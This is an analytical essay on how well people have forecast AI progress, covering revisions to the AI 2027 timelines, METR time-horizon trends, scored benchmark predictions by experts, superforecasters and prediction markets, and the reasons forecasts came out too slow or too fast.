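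Peter Johnson, who gave feedback on the simulation, suggested or inspired several corrections. The most important, made in May 2025, took better account of diminishing returns, where each improvement in software takes more research than the last. It moved the median forecast 13 months later with the time-horizon method and eight months later with the benchmarks-and-gaps method. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with benchmarks and gaps.

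### Five revisions in eighteen months

The May 2025 corrections were the first of five revisions. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single model, which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

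Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also checked their scenario against events. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objects that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the boost that AI gives to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

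In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. It reduced the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and new models continued the fast trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also cut the target horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

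By August, the AI Futures Project thought the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. It therefore added a method based on revenue and another based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

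All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this a probability of under 4%. A speedup of that size would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure.

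All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The simple extrapolations in the update give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

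The full model gives February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. But few of the simulated futures match, because the model gave that result a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have not firmly concluded why. Until they do, the February date deserves less trust than the simple extrapolations.

The revision also relies heavily on METR's number. The low end of METR's range is an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of the gain, its contribution would then be about 1.2 times, not 1.7. Outsiders can't check the number against the redacted evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra, who works at METR, also wants much more concrete evidence.

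Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who had confirmed METR's result with public data, rejects part of what the forecasters conclude from it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Many people with longer timelines already accept that AI may automate such research but expect progress in other fields to wait for data from those fields, so they have no reason to change their minds because of the METR report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

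### When trends stop being a guide

A new training method can make forecasters' measurements a poor guide to what they want to predict. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judge models from late 2024 estimated the mathematical ability of newer models. Their average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from early 2025 but 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which they underestimated. The error was still 3.37 when the models' written reasoning was hidden from the judges, so the unfamiliar text did not account for all of it.

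Forecasters can at least notice such a change quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves of the best attainable scores against open-weight models from the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics problems, more models than expected beat the curve, especially in the earliest test. The researchers treat such a surplus as a sign that the curve needs refitting, but it appears only once the new models exist, so it can't help predict them.

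Fitting an S-shaped curve to test scores requires assuming a maximum score, which is hard to estimate while scores are low, as the disagreement over RE-Bench shows. If faulty questions make the real maximum lower than the assumed one, the curve can give a date for a score that no model will reach. Elo ratings have no maximum, which is one reason Pimpale and colleagues liked them. But they only compare models with each other, so the same rating can mean something different once the comparison includes new models.

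Forecasts also fail when the target differs from the tasks behind the trend. Cotra estimated how fast methods improve mainly from how much less computation later researchers needed to match the results of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. Matching AlexNet was easy and had little room left for improvement, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster.

Critics of METR's horizon mostly worry about the opposite error, overestimating what AI can do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR's longer tasks average only 3.2 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale, and none scores above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The article also cites ARC-AGI-2 as a test that models could hardly do at all, but they solved it within a year. The objection about messiness still stands, because METR's finding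 that performance on messy tasks improves at a similar rate comes from tasks in the lower half of the scale. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, though the forecasters had warned of a possible gap.

Even within software, extending METR's trend can give a date that is too late or too early. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, where its author had expected only four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, while Naam's comparison for OpenAI gives 33 times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach a given horizon about 16 months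 earlier than METR's trend predicts on the easily checked tasks, and four to 18 months later on the companies' own tasks.

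## How well people predicted the lags

People make many forecasts of AI progress by judgement instead of by fitting a curve. They read the evidence, look for similar cases and choose a number. Anyone can check that number later if the question specifies a test and a date.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the record score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

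For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and 68%. On MATH, the forecasters had in effect expected the odds of solving a problem to double, but the odds rose almost 14-fold. They had predicted a score just above 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. Models reached about that score ten months after the forecast, instead of the nearly four years predicted.

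The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have overestimated progress. The MMLU miss is harder to explain by the timing of the deadline. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately altered pictures.

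Hypermind's software also limited how uncertain a forecaster could be, but that limit can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score without such a limit. The score that models reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt then made public forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

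### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with events up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

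Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
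| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | mostly about 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | mostly about 4% | no separate figure | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panellists about FrontierMath, but models passed Todd's forecast of 32% about a year early. They reached 94%, close to the 97% Todd forecast for 2030. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark explain part of the 62-point gap between the 32% forecast and the result, but the forecast was too low even for the uncorrected version.

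Predictions were furthest off for unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

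By Todd's count, three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Revenue is the only question on which Todd may prove too optimistic.

Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18. By this rule, leaders can underestimate the wait by up to a factor of three. The 2021 forecasters did not do much worse in proportion, overestimating the wait for 50% on MATH by a factor of between four and five. But a six-month promise would be at most a year late, while the MATH forecast was off by three years.

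### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* directly compares the two groups on four AI questions from a 2022 tournament. It reports the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
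| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the probability of this combination would be 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts'. The questions aren't independent, because better language models help with all of them, so the four misses may reflect one large misjudgement. Over all 38 resolved questions, including those about energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

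LEAP's members have also underestimated how fast models improve. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% means five problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

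In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% horizon at the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was open. Naam's chart shows about four hours for the same model. The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

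Forecasters can also score well because of how a question defines success, rather than because they predicted AI progress accurately. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

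AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, but the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years before recognising a solution, so it can't recognise this one before September 2028. Everyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will score well, including those who thought AI was decades away from such a result. Recognition of the only earlier solution took more than seven years, and a similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve as "no".

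People who follow AI closely did much better on a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 respondents, mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, which explain AI progress to the public. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
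|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some respondents knew that o3, announced in December 2024, had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. This made forecasting easier, though a forecast within one percentage point on FrontierMath is still impressive. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

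### Bets and lists of things AI can't do

Claims about what AI can't do are easier to check if they come with a date. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions for the year, including some about what AI would still be unable to do in December. Its post *Hurtling through 2026* scores them five months early. One prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a summer of new theorems, the blog's author thought this had clearly failed, but on closer inspection the case was ambiguous. Another prediction, that AI would not win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player, runs until 31 December.

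As with Alexander's bet on image generators, people disagree over what counts as success in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a 2025 dispute in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two.

Less than a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that Cowen's condition had probably come true. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, rejects this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compared AI with old human forecasts that nobody had updated, and that superforecasters normally work in teams.

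A separate contest avoids part of this objection because people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Cowen's estimate therefore looks much closer than Silver's. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so under a strict definition of "the best human forecasters", AI arguably hasn't matched them yet.

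### Markets on benchmarks and on what follows them

On a prediction market, people trade on the answer to a question, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold, where traders use play money, has a market called *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. In December 2024, its median year was 2028, and 2026 had a 15% chance. By July 2025, the chance for 2026 had risen to 41%, making it the most likely year. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on the corrected problems in June 2026. The traders' July forecast was therefore close, but a month later most LEAP panellists predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026.

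In another series of markets on Manifold, traders estimate how long after a model solves a benchmark the matching ability will appear in the world. *Benchmark Gap #1* links to several of these markets. One is about how long people will keep writing code after a model solves the current software engineering benchmarks. The estimate in March 2026 was 8.1, presumably in years. If that period began in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, people would stop writing code around 2034.

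In other markets in the series, Manifold users bet on whether the gap will be under two years. In October 2025, they gave a 73% chance that "entry level" AI programmers would be in use in industry within two years of a model becoming superhuman at competitive programming. They gave a 67% chance that entry-level AI data analysts would be in use within two years of a single model scoring at least 95% on MATH, on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and on miniF2F, a set of formal proofs.

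Traders in these markets bet directly on a delay that most forecasts leave out, but neither the start nor the end of that delay is well defined. There is no agreed definition of an entry-level AI programmer, and companies might use AI for half of a junior employee's tasks without ever replacing the job. The delay for data analysts may never begin, because MMLU's faulty questions may make a score of 95% impossible. The prices are more useful as a record of what traders believed than as measurements of the delay.

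### Why people were too slow

Many forecasters took a low score as a sign of a lasting limit. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. In LEAP's 2025 survey, several sceptics about the Millennium problems pointed out that models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Within about a year, models had solved every problem in that tier.

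Todd made a related mistake by underestimating early gains. In terms of odds, a two-point rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

People also predict scores too close to the current model's. A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that seeing the current score on the website led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' first predictions gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Most had apparently not accounted for the jump to 50.3% that summer, and their later predictions were much higher.

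At least one miss came mostly from underestimating growth, rather than from an outdated starting point. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion.

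In early 2025, forecasters also had to decide whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge with only a year of faster progress as evidence, but the faster trend continued. Todd stopped hedging at the end of 2025, and the forecasts after that were better.

Errors about which tasks are hard for machines are harder to correct, because people judge difficulty by their own experience. Mayland tried to avoid this by recalling Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse. The sceptics on LEAP's panel argued that Millennium problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs and perhaps an entirely new kind of AI. Todd had likewise expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

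AI Digest's respondents made a similar error about weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025. A model could get the high rating by helping people with basic training create a known threat, and OpenAI's models reached that level. Many respondents had focused on the other way to get the rating, inventing new threats, which they thought models would struggle to do.

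Many people were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how AI will rank in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half can be right.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters sometimes expected faster progress than occurred, even on benchmarks. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) shows a median forecast of 65.7% from 15 people in early 2025. The result was 40.7%, below even their lower quartile of 52%. AI Digest's respondents predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected scores to reach the benchmark's ceiling quickly. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress overall than occurred. At the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo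 measured, its milestones took between a third and a half longer than predicted.

Predictions that AI will change how people work have often come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five prominent forecasts it has settled. Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was about a benchmark-like event, the gold-medal result at the 2025 olympiad.

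Five forecasts are a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones, so a company leader with a bold deadline is more likely to appear there than an economist who expected little change. Still, the list is some evidence that Todd's verdict on company leaders is too kind when it comes to predictions about jobs.

Forecasts look more accurate in a broader sample. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* called their forecasts "just right" overall, although AI was writing school essays earlier than they had predicted and still couldn't fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds, which they had expected by then.

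Adoption can come sooner than people expect. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, which suggests that customers found AI useful sooner than even enthusiasts had thought. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Forecasters seem most likely to expect progress too soon when it depends on building and approving physical things. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters who expected AI progress to take longer than it did predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The machines removed 0.01 million. Driverless taxis will provide another test. They made an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland expects that share to double each year, reaching 2.2% in 2027, because companies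 have to meet new rules in every city and build every car. LEAP's median expert predicted 7.3%, which would require the share to triple each year.
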